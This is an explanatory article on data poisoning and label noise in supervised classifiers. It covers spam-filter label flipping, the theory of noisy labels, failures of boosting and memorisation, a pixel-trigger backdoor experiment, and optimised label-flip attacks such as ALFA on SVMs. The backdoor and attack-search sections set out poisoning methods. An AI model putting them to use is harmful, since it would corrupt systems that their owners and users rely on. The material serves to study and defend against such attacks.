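# Data poisoning and distribution skew in supervised learning: how corrupted labels undermine a classifier

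## What does it mean to poison a classifier's training data?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. Spammers poison mail filters by marking their own mail as "not spam" in bulk. Training treats each of these labels as correct, so the next version of the filter lets that mail through.

An attacker can poison a spam filter's training data without breaking into anything, because the filter's owner invites the public to supply the labels. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts on Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Such attacks can work because of how a filter learns.

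### How a spam filter learns

A spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its inputs are messages, and its classes are spam and legitimate mail. In supervised learning, the designers collect examples, each an input paired with a label that gives its class. A training algorithm then searches for the rule that best fits the examples, so the designers don't write the rule themselves.

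The filter first turns a message into numbers, for instance a 1 for each word in its vocabulary that occurs in the message and a 0 for each that doesn't. From these numbers it computes a score between 0 and 1 for the class "spam". People often read the score as a probability, which is safe only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. The filter then compares the score with a threshold and, for example, sends the message to the spam folder if the score is above 0.5. Every possible message can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per word, and the decision boundary is where the predicted class changes in that space.

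"Fits best" has an exact meaning. A loss function puts a number on how far a prediction lies from the label, and training looks for the rule with the smallest total. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the common recipe, which in slightly simplified notation is:

f* = the f that minimises Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here x is a message, y its label (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate), f a candidate rule and ℓ the loss. The sum runs over all training examples. The last term, ρ, penalizes complicated rules, and λ sets its weight. The formula includes each message's label but not its true class, so a false label enters the sum in the same way as a correct one.

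In a hypothetical training set, 100 messages share a sales phrase, and the filter cannot otherwise tell them apart. Ninety are labeled "spam" and ten "legitimate", but the filter has to give them all the same score p. Logarithmic loss, a common choice, adds −log p for each spam message and −log(1 − p) for each legitimate one. Leaving the penalty term aside, the total is −90 log p − 10 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9, the share of the group labeled spam. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks messages containing the phrase.

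Now a spammer sends 100 more messages with the phrase and reports every one as legitimate. Only 90 of the 200 messages with the phrase are now labeled spam, so its score drops to 0.45 and the phrase gets through. If the training set held 10,000 messages before, the spammer's additions make up just under 1% of the new set. This is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that an attacker has altered or added. Real filters weigh many words at once, so the effect is rarely this simple, but the mechanism is the same.

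### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter handles 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam:

| | Filter blocks | Filter delivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 10 | 890 | 900 |

Security researchers usually call the harmful class "positive", so the 10 blocked legitimate messages are false positives and the 20 delivered spam messages are false negatives. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here 970 of 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are spam, here 80 of 90, or about 89%. Recall is the share of spam that the filter blocks, here 80 of 100, or 80%.

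Accuracy overstates how well a filter works when one class is rare. A filter that delivered all of this mail would be right 90% of the time but catch no spam, so its recall would be zero. Raising the threshold for marking mail as spam usually blocks less legitimate mail but lets more spam through, so precision tends to rise as recall falls.

In practice, the counts are partly guesswork. *The War Against Spam* (2007), Google's account of its early mail filtering, infers high precision from how rarely users feel the need to check their spam folders. This is weak evidence, because users who never open the folder won't find legitimate mail misfiled there. The test messages also need labels, and if those come from the same user reports that spammers are manipulating, the table can show good results while the filter fails.

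### Noise, poisoning and skew

Labels can be wrong without an attacker, as when users press the wrong button or tired annotators misread messages. Random label noise means wrong labels that fall by chance, regardless of the damage they do. In the example above, the spammer's 100 false labels were all on messages containing one phrase, and they lowered its score from 0.90 to 0.45. If 100 wrong labels were instead scattered at random over the original 10,000 messages, about one would fall among the 100 containing the phrase. The score would drop to roughly 0.89, a change too small for anyone to notice.

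Distribution skew is a different fault, in which the mix of examples in training doesn't match the mix the classifier is used on. It can occur even when every label is correct. A spam filter trained on an accounting firm's mail, where nearly every message about luxury watches is spam, will do badly at a watchmaker's. The mismatch may also be in the class prior, the share of all cases that belong to a class. For example, half the training messages may be spam, compared with a tenth of the mail in the inbox.

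Skew harms a classifier because training minimises the loss on old mail as a stand-in for the loss on new mail. This is sound only if both come from the same distribution, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. They point out that real data often violate this assumption even without an attacker, and that an attacker with some control over the training data or the later inputs can easily break it on purpose.

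Skew can be accidental or deliberate, and deliberate skew is poisoning even when every label is correct. Barreno and colleagues give an example in which a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Beforehand, he sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot distinguish the two. Users correctly label the harmless message as legitimate, and the filter learns to pass the spam. In the earlier example, 100 correct labels on 100 harmless messages would lower the score to 0.45, just as 100 false labels did. The spammer has to get his messages into the training set before the campaign starts, and the method is less effective for spam full of words that strongly indicate spam.

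Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely known statistical spam filter, useless. The attack messages were spam padded with ordinary words. All of them were correctly labeled as spam, but training on them led the filter to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases:

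| | Some labels are wrong | All labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | Label noise | Accidental skew |
| By design | Label flipping | Engineered skew and other "clean-label" poisoning |

Label flipping is poisoning that changes labels but not inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks in nearly the same way: some alter only labels, some perturb inputs and keep the labels, and some do both or fabricate examples. The mistakes in the accidental row aren't always random, since every annotator might misread the same kind of newsletter. Accidental errors that follow a pattern may hurt a filter much as an attack would, and the data alone may not be enough to tell the two apart.

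Practitioners use these terms less consistently than the table does. Bursztein classes the false "not spam" reports as "model skewing", meaning any pollution of the training data that shifts the boundary in the attacker's favour, although those reports corrupt the labels as well as the mix. The security non-profit OWASP also includes model skewing in its list of machine-learning risks. According to Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023), the term covers attackers who use a system's feedback process to retrain the model towards an outcome they want. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with partners in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, treats maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks.

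### Two ways to classify an attack

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks on learning systems along three axes, one of which is influence. A causative attack changes what the model learns through its training data, and only this kind of attack is poisoning. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the trained model gets wrong, as when a spammer misspells a telltale word to get past a filter.

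Another axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack causes false negatives, which let bad items in. An availability attack causes false positives, which keep good items out, and if a filter blocks enough real mail, its owner will switch it off. The last axis is specificity. A targeted attack aims at a particular message, while an indiscriminate one aims at a broad class of them. The axes are independent, so there are eight combinations, though the researchers acknowledge that each axis is really a spectrum. The watch message is a causative integrity attack. It is targeted if the spammer needs to get one particular pitch through, and indiscriminate if any of a hundred variants would do.

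The scheme has an odd gap in its treatment of labels. Its formal model assumes that the learner can obtain the true labels of its training data, which the "not spam" campaigns contradict. Its discussion of attackers is less strict, and says only that it is sometimes safe to assume the attacker cannot influence the labels, for example when the data is carefully labelled by hand.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, classifies attackers by what they control, including whether they control the labels. An attacker who can submit examples but not label them is limited to clean-label poisoning. The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they know: white-box attackers know the training data and the model in full, black-box attackers know almost nothing and at most send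 queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box attacks are the least realistic, and researchers study them mainly to find out how bad the worst case is.

Both schemes use the words "integrity" and "availability", but the words have different meanings in each. In the NIST scheme of Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all inputs until it is unusable, and integrity poisoning makes it err on a small set of inputs in the way the attacker wants. This scheme combines specificity with the kind of harm, while the older scheme keeps them separate. Suppose an attacker trains a filter to block one particular legitimate message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. Under the older scheme, this is a targeted availability attack because it keeps out legitimate mail. Under NIST's definitions, it looks like targeted poisoning and therefore a breach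 of integrity.

The NIST categories also overlap a little. Vassilev and colleagues classify as availability attacks some that target detectors guarding industrial control systems. The attacker mimics the signals of corrupted sensors during training so that a later, real attack goes undetected. Because a missed attack is a false negative, this poisoning would clearly count as an integrity attack under the older scheme.

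For a classifier that guards something, the older question of which kind of error increased seems the better one to ask first. Missed fraud and blocked customers are different losses, often borne by different people, and a general decline in accuracy doesn't show which of them grew. NIST's question about control over labels is also useful. The terms for specificity are settled enough to use. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to raise the error rate in general, while targeted poisoning is meant to cause errors only on chosen inputs or one chosen class. A backdoor, which makes the model err only when some trigger is present, is closely related to targeted poisoning.

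### How attackers reach the labels

User reports are the most exposed route for poisoning because anyone with an account can use them to add training data. Bursztein describes people who report a competitor's legitimate content as abusive, for revenge or business gain. He advises designers to assume that somebody will abuse any feedback mechanism they build.

The usual alternative to having the public label data is to hire annotators, but this protects a system only to the extent that the annotators can be trusted. NSA and its partners warn in joint guidance that data collected or curated by a third party may be inaccurate by accident or through malice. This applies to annotators who are careless as well as to those who have been bribed.

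Many developers train on public data instead of collecting their own. Zhao and colleagues name open datasets, web scraping and data vendors as points of entry for poisoned data, and add that the volume of data makes it impractical to inspect every example. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which an attacker with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

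Insiders don't need such methods. An employee with write access to the label store can change a column of labels directly, which is why the NSA and its partners tell organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives.

The last route is the least obvious, because the system itself supplies the labels. A bank may label every approved, undisputed payment as legitimate and train its next fraud detector on those labels. Any fraud that was approved and never reported then enters the training data as a legitimate payment. The data is skewed even without an attacker, because the bank never learns how the payments it blocked would have turned out. Malware classifiers have a similar weakness, because anyone can submit files to the services that gather samples, and antivirus signatures often provide the labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident at one such service,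 VirusTotal, where somebody submitted near-copies of a ransomware family so that classifiers would misclassify that family.

They also caution that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Bursztein's remark that Google sees such attempts regularly seems to conflict with this, but the attackers' choice of systems explains the difference. In the incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, including those involving Gmail and VirusTotal, the models kept updating on newly received data after release, and the attackers relied on this. An outsider has little opportunity to tamper with a fixed, privately labelled dataset. In a retraining loop, a deployed model's decisions and its users' reports become its next training data, so an outsider can try again at every update.

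## How do random wrong labels change what a classifier learns?

If a spam filter has plenty of examples and a flexible enough model, one line of algebra is enough to calculate how random labelling mistakes change its scores. Real filters often have too few examples or too inflexible a model, and the same mistakes can then do more harm.

### The noisy score

Let p be the true probability that a message with certain features is spam. Labellers mark a spam message as legitimate with probability a, and a legitimate message as spam with probability b. A message can get the label "spam" because it is spam and the labeller was right, which has probability p(1 − a), or because it is legitimate and the labeller was wrong, which has probability (1 − p)b. Adding the two gives the probability of a "spam" label:

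s = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p

A filter trained with logarithmic loss learns the share of "spam" labels among messages it can't tell apart, as in the sales phrase example. With unlimited data, its score is therefore s instead of the p its designers wanted. The derivation assumes that a and b are the same for every message in a class. It also assumes, as *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) does in its formal set-up, that the noise changes only the labels and not the mix of inputs.

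As long as a + b is less than 1, s rises with p, so the filter still ranks messages in the right order. Its decisions may change all the same. The filter blocks a message when s is above 0.5, and solving for p shows what this means in terms of the true probability:

p > (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b)

If labellers make both mistakes equally often, with a = b = 0.2, the cut on the true probability is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The filter makes exactly the decisions it would have made with perfect labels, although a fifth of its labels are wrong. If they miss 40% of the spam and never mislabel legitimate mail, so that a = 0.4 and b = 0, the cut moves to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The filter now delivers messages that are quite likely to be spam:

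| True probability of spam | Score when a = b = 0.2 | Score when a = 0.4, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong labels is a poor predictor of the damage. If a tenth of the mail is spam, the one-sided mistakes affect only 4% of all labels but move the boundary a long way, while the balanced mistakes affect 20% and don't move it. Balanced noise does compress the scores into the range from 0.2 to 0.8, which matters for any system that acts only on very high scores.

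A designer who knew a and b could undo the shift, for instance by lowering the threshold to 0.3 in the one-sided case or by correcting the loss, but finding a and b is harder than making the correction.

Similar reasoning applies to more than two classes. If a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong classes, the right class remains the most common label until the flip rate reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that below this limit, certain neural networks approach the best possible classifier as the amount of training data grows, with no special treatment of the noise.

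### The price in extra examples

Even balanced noise makes learning harder when examples are limited. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) quantified this effect for a learner whose labels each flip independently with probability r < 1/2. They give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from searches that occasionally miss the contraband.

When a share r of labels is flipped at random, a rule that is wrong on a share ε of all cases disagrees with a label when either the rule or the label is wrong, but not both. This happens at the rate ε(1 − r) + (1 − ε)r, which simplifies to r + ε(1 − 2r). A perfect rule disagrees at the rate r. The learner has to find the better rule from the gap between the two rates, ε(1 − 2r), which shrinks as noise increases. With 40% of labels flipped, a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases disagrees with 42% of the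 labels, and a perfect rule disagrees with 40%.

Telling such close frequencies apart takes a large sample. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so if the gap is half as large, four times as many examples are needed. The number required is therefore proportional to 1/(1 − 2r)². *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) expresses this by equating D noisy examples with about D(1 − 2r)² clean ones.

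| Labels flipped | Examples needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

The figures come from a theoretical bound, and a particular filter may do better or worse. But they explain why a little random noise often goes unnoticed in a large dataset, and why a classifier needs so many more examples when the noise rate is near one half.

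More data helps only if the noise is the same everywhere. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample, adapted here to email. Suppose all the mail is spam, nine-tenths of it of a common kind and one-tenth of a rare kind. Labellers get the common kind wrong 48% of the time and the rare kind 60% of the time. The correct rule, "everything is spam", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that lets the rare kind through disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that minimises disagreements will therefore tend to pick the wrong rule, and more data will make it more certain to do so. The average error rate is below one half, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

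Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training labels can be computationally infeasible, even among very simple rules. Practical learners therefore minimise a smooth loss, which is easier, but some of these losses perform poorly when labels are noisy.

### Losses that grow with distance

Boosting algorithms build a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple rules, adjusting one weight at a time to reduce a total loss. Users of AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, noticed early on that it can do badly on noisy data. Its loss for each example is e^(−m), where the margin m is the size of the vote, positive if the vote agrees with the label and negative if it doesn't. This loss is convex and gets steeper as the margin becomes more negative, so the penalty for a mistake keeps growing with the example's distance from the decision boundary.

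That makes sense when the label is right. But if a wrong label falls on an easy example, one far from the boundary on the correct side, any good rule looks confidently wrong about it. The learner can then lower its total loss by changing the rule, even if this creates new errors elsewhere.

Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, turned this intuition into a proof with only four training examples. Each is a point with two coordinates, each belongs to the positive class, and γ is a small number:

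- an easy point at (1, 0)
- two identical points at (γ, −γ), which they call the "penalizers"
- one point at (γ, 5γ), which they call the "puller"

The classifier computes α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. Putting all the weight on the first coordinate classifies every point correctly. Without noise, the learner can raise α₁ until even the three points near the boundary have a comfortable margin.

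Suppose random noise flips each label with some small probability. The flipped copies of the easy point then incur a large loss if α₁ is large, so α₁ stays modest, and the other three points get almost no margin from it because γ is tiny. Raising α₂ doesn't change the loss at the easy point, whose second coordinate is zero. Each unit of α₂ adds 5γ to the margin at the puller and subtracts γ at each of the two penalizers, so the learner keeps raising it, well past α₁. Both penalizers then fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and the classifier is wrong on half of the examples, no better than random guessing. This happens at any noise rate above zero if γ is small enough. Long and Servedio proved that neither stopping the training early nor capping the weights prevents this failure.

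Besides AdaBoost, *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists MadaBoost and LogitBoost among the boosters the result covers. LogitBoost minimises the same logistic loss as ordinary logistic regression. The result is consistent with the noisy-score formula, under which all four points should get the same score, 1 − r, but no weighted sum of the two coordinates can produce equal scores here, because the easy point lies so much farther out than the others.

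Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, therefore attribute the failure to the restriction to linear rules rather than to the convex loss. Long and Servedio had made a similar point: an algorithm free to choose any function could give all errors the same loss by making every prediction with the same low confidence. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014), however, reports experiments in which changing the loss helped: BrownBoost, a booster with a non-convex loss, coped with noise that misled the usual boosters. The failure seems to require both a convex loss and linear rules, so a designer can address it by changing either one. The failure is also a worst case, on data constructed to produce it, and most datasets will cause less trouble.

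### Networks that memorise their labels

A richer model avoids that problem, but it may fit every wrong label individually. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A standard image network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of them.

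When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. Test error rose steadily as the proportion of random labels increased.

The noisy-score formula depends on averaging, which memorisation prevents. The filter in the sales-phrase example had to give 100 messages a single score, so a few wrong labels could shift that score only slightly. A network that can tell every image apart can give each one a score that matches its own label, right or wrong. But the ability to memorise doesn't determine how much a network will learn, since the same networks do well on new images when the labels are genuine. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle worth explaining.

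Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that a classifier can learn a great deal even when most of its training labels are random. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional network still classified 91% of test images correctly with 100 random labels for every clean one. Only about 11% of its training labels were right, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one.

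They suggest that random labels pull the network's weights in conflicting directions and roughly cancel out within each batch of training examples, whereas the correct labels all pull the same way. The network still needs enough correct labels to learn from. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when noisy ones outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 at fifty to one. Zhang and colleagues had replaced correct labels with random ones, so in their experiments more noise also meant fewer correct examples.

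Angluin and Laird's factor predicts much the same growth. In a two-class problem with α random labels for every clean one, 1 − 2r equals 1/(1 + α), so the total number of examples has to grow as (1 + α)² and the number of clean ones as 1 + α. When α rises from 10 to 50, the number of clean examples needed grows by a factor of 4.6, and Rolnick and colleagues observed a factor of five. The comparison is rough because MNIST has ten classes, but it suggests that the networks were about as sensitive to noise as the factor predicts.

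Their set-up was also favourable in some respects. They chose the best learning rate for each noise level, and they assumed that no adversary picked the labels. Most of the noisy examples were repeats of the same images with different labels, which should make any single wrong label harder to memorise. However, a smaller test without repeats gave nearly identical results.

### What recent experiments add

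A network can memorise wrong labels and still learn the underlying rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By training step 4,000, the models gave the right answer to nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although they had never been shown those answers. They memorised the wrong answers only later. By the end, they reproduced the errors and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

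In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113) with 80% of the training labels wrong. The networks answered new sums poorly. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, the networks answered new sums almost perfectly. They had learned the rule, but the memorised errors were interfering with their answers. This method depended on knowing in advance that modular addition has a periodic solution, and no comparable formula is known for spam. A general method for separating the rule from the memorised errors helped less.

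The two studies differ on whether a network learns the right or the wrong labels first. Liu and Lu found that accuracy on the wrong labels rose sooner than accuracy on the right ones, both on the sums and on MNIST. They used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole dataset, and large networks are rarely trained that way. Even so, their result weakens the common assumption that a network learns the clean examples first and that stopping training early will keep it from learning the bad ones.

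Evidence also suggests that suppressing memorisation helps. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a network trained on ImageNet with 10% label noise did best on test images when a penalty stopped it from fitting many of the wrong labels.

In an experiment at Intel that is closer to everyday text classification, Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model of about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a ticket. With 2,818 training examples and no added noise, the model was right 86.9% of the time. Flipping 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference, but flipping 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and flipping 40% lowered it by 8.7.

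Khan and Misri found that confusable wrong labels did more harm than random ones. When they gave each corrupted example the wrong option that the model most easily confused with the right one, 20% noise lowered performance by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random flips at the same rate. The right option still had about 80% of the labels in both cases, so with unlimited data neither kind of noise should have changed the best decision. Rolnick and colleagues had found no extra harm from confusable labels on MNIST. Khan and Misri's small dataset may explain the difference, but they also used their test items to decide which options were confusable, which could exaggerate the effect.

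In every noisy run, the model's average confidence fell below its accuracy. The noisy-score formula predicts this, since a model that fits labels that are wrong 20% of the time should be at most about 80% confident. Khan and Misri ran each noise setting only once, and language models wrote both the messages and the labels, so the exact size of the effects may not carry over to real mail.

### Three classifiers, the same random flips

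The harm from label noise also depends on the type of classifier. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared three types on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. From each collection they took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images in ten classes. They picked 5, 10 or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. They call this a label-flipping attack, but it works as random noise because they didn't choose the labels to cause a particular effect.

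Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both score an image by a weighted sum of its pixels. The random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees, each of which classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no questions about pixels. Accuracy on the clean test images, in per cent, was as follows:

| Dataset and classifier | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
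| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

At 20% noise on MNIST, logistic regression lost about seven points and the random forest less than one. Khan and Abusaqer don't explain the difference, but averaging across trees is a plausible reason. Each tree in a random forest normally learns from a different random resample of the images and considers a different random selection of pixels at each split. A single deep tree can memorise the wrong labels in its sample, but a mislabelled image affects a tree's predictions only for test images that end up in the same branch.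 The trees group images differently, so their mistakes tend to differ. If 30 of the 100 trees are wrong about a digit and their votes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the right class still wins with 70 votes to three or four for each of the others.

The linear models have no such vote to limit the effect of wrong labels. Each fits 7,850 weights to 8,000 images, so it can fit individual wrong labels. The loss on a misclassified image also grows with its distance from the boundary, so a mislabelled image far from the boundary can change the weights a lot, as in Long and Servedio's example. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

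The experiment is also small and uses a single random seed, so each figure reflects one selection of images and one draw of wrong labels. With 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about half a percentage point from chance alone. The seven-point fall is far too large for chance of this kind to explain, but the forest's losses are small enough that it could explain them. On Fashion-MNIST, the forest did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%. The results support the claim that this forest withstood random flips better than these linear models did, but they are weak evidence of how much better. They don't cover neural networks, larger datasets or labels that an attacker has chosen.

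Khan and Abusaqer also planted a backdoor in the same three classifiers. They stamped a 3×3-pixel white square in the bottom-right corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They then stamped the square on test images from the other classes. Across all models, datasets and poisoning rates, the classifiers assigned between 96.67% and 100% of these images to class 0. Accuracy on unstamped images fell by at most 1.15 points on MNIST and 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST.

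The forest was steady under random flips, but it was among the easiest classifiers to compromise. On MNIST, it classified every stamped image as class 0 even at the lowest poisoning rate (400 of 8,000 images). Its accuracy on ordinary images was 94.80%, slightly higher than without poisoning. Averaging the trees' votes gives no protection here because the poisoned images all have the same square and label, so the trees make the same mistake.

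## How much more damage does an attacker do by choosing which labels to flip?

Take ten training points on a line, numbered by position. Points 1 to 5 are negative and points 6 to 10 are positive. The learner picks the cut with the fewest training errors and classifies everything to the right of it as positive, so with clean labels the cut falls at 5.5. An attacker who can flip two labels has 45 pairs to choose from, and some do far more harm than others:

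| Labels flipped | Where the cut falls | Training errors left | Points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 10 | 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 7.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 8.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 and 9 | 5.5 or 9.5 (a tie) | 2 | 0 or 4 |

Flipping the labels of points 1 and 10 doesn't move the cut, because every other cut makes more than two errors. Flipping the labels of 6 and 7 moves it to 7.5. The learner then fits all ten training labels, so the designer sees no training error, but it gets the true labels of a fifth of the points wrong.

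Flipping both 7 and 8 is worse still. Flipping only 8 leaves the cut at 5.5, and flipping only 7 makes the cuts at 5.5 and 7.5 tie. Together, the two flips move the cut to 8.5, so the learner also gets point 6 wrong, even though its label is correct.

If the learner breaks ties in favour of the cut nearest 5.5, 26 of the 45 pairs leave the cut where it was, so an attacker who picked a pair at random would usually do no damage. The average pair makes the learner misclassify 5.6% of the points, compared with 30% for the most damaging pair.

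### The attacker's search

On a real dataset, the attacker faces two nested optimisations. Let zᵢ be 1 if he flips label i and 0 if he leaves it alone, and let y′ᵢ be the label that results. With at most k flips, he wants to:

- choose z to maximise Σ ℓ(y, f_z(x)), summed over clean test data
- given that f_z is the rule f that minimises Σ ℓ(y′ᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λρ(f), summed over the training data

The second line is the ordinary training procedure, applied to the altered labels. The attacker controls the labels but not the training, so he has to predict how each set of flips will change the victim's classifier.

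The direct way to do this is to retrain the classifier for every possible set of flips, but that is feasible only for tiny datasets. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to flip 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, started such a search on a 12-core workstation and stopped it after a month. Even the simplest problems of this nested type are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves them all efficiently. Flipping the most promising label first and then the next isn't reliable either, because flips can work in combination, as 7 and 8 do above.

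Researchers therefore use heuristics, and much of the early work attacked SVMs. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, generated many candidate sets of flips and kept the one that caused the most test error. Their method favours examples that the clean classifier gets right by a wide margin, because false labels on these change the classifier more. It also draws a random line through the data and favours flips that rotate the boundary towards it, so that the effects of the false labels don't cancel out.

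Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's method, ALFA, replaces the attacker's goal with one that is easier to compute. It looks for labels that have a high loss under the original classifier but a low loss under the retrained one. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the classifier fixed, choose the flips within the budget that best meet this goal.
2. With the flips fixed, retrain the classifier.

ALFA allows fractional flips during the search to make the first step easy, then converts the largest ones into real flips at the end. The search usually converged within ten rounds and took about three seconds for 300 examples. It isn't guaranteed to find the best set of labels to flip.

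For a first test, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert generated two-dimensional data, some with a straight boundary between the classes and some with a curved one. They trained SVMs on 100 examples, with 20 labels flipped, and tested them on 800. They compared ALFA with random flips and with two simple rules, which flip the examples nearest to the boundary or furthest from it. Some of the SVMs were linear, and others used an RBF kernel, which scores a point by its closeness to the training examples and so allows a curved boundary. The test error, in per cent, was as follows:

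| Boundary and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear SVM | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Straight, RBF SVM | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Curved, linear SVM | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Curved, RBF SVM | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

Random flips added at most about five points of error, while ALFA added between 20 and 36.

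### Why distant false labels can do more harm

Flipping the furthest points did more damage than flipping the nearest ones in all four rows. In the example on the line, flips at the far ends did nothing because the learner counted errors, whereas an SVM's loss, like AdaBoost's, grows with an error's distance from the boundary. With labels y of +1 and −1, the SVM's hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. The loss is zero for an example on the correct side with a margin of at least 1.

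Suppose the attacker flips the labels of points 9 and 10 to negative. The learner that counts errors keeps its cut at 5.5, because two errors are still the fewest possible. A linear SVM ends up classifying all ten points as negative. The constant rule f(x) = −1 has no loss on the seven points now labelled negative and a loss of 2 on each of the other three, for a total of 6. The best line that crosses zero at 5.5 has a total loss of 7.6, of which 5.2 comes from the two distant false labels. The usual penalty on large weights also favours the constant rule, whose weight is zero. Judged by the original labels, the SVM is therefore wrong on half the points, while the learner that counts errors is wrong on none.

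The flipped points need to be far from the cut and pull it in the same direction. If the attacker flips 1 and 10, the two pulls cancel, and even the SVM's cut stays at 5.5.

### Chosen flips on real data

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also ran the attacks on ten public datasets and measured what share of the labels each strategy had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing. With 200 training examples and an RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on every dataset, between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels. Random flipping needed between 6.6% and 41.8%, roughly two to three and a half times as many as ALFA, depending on the dataset.

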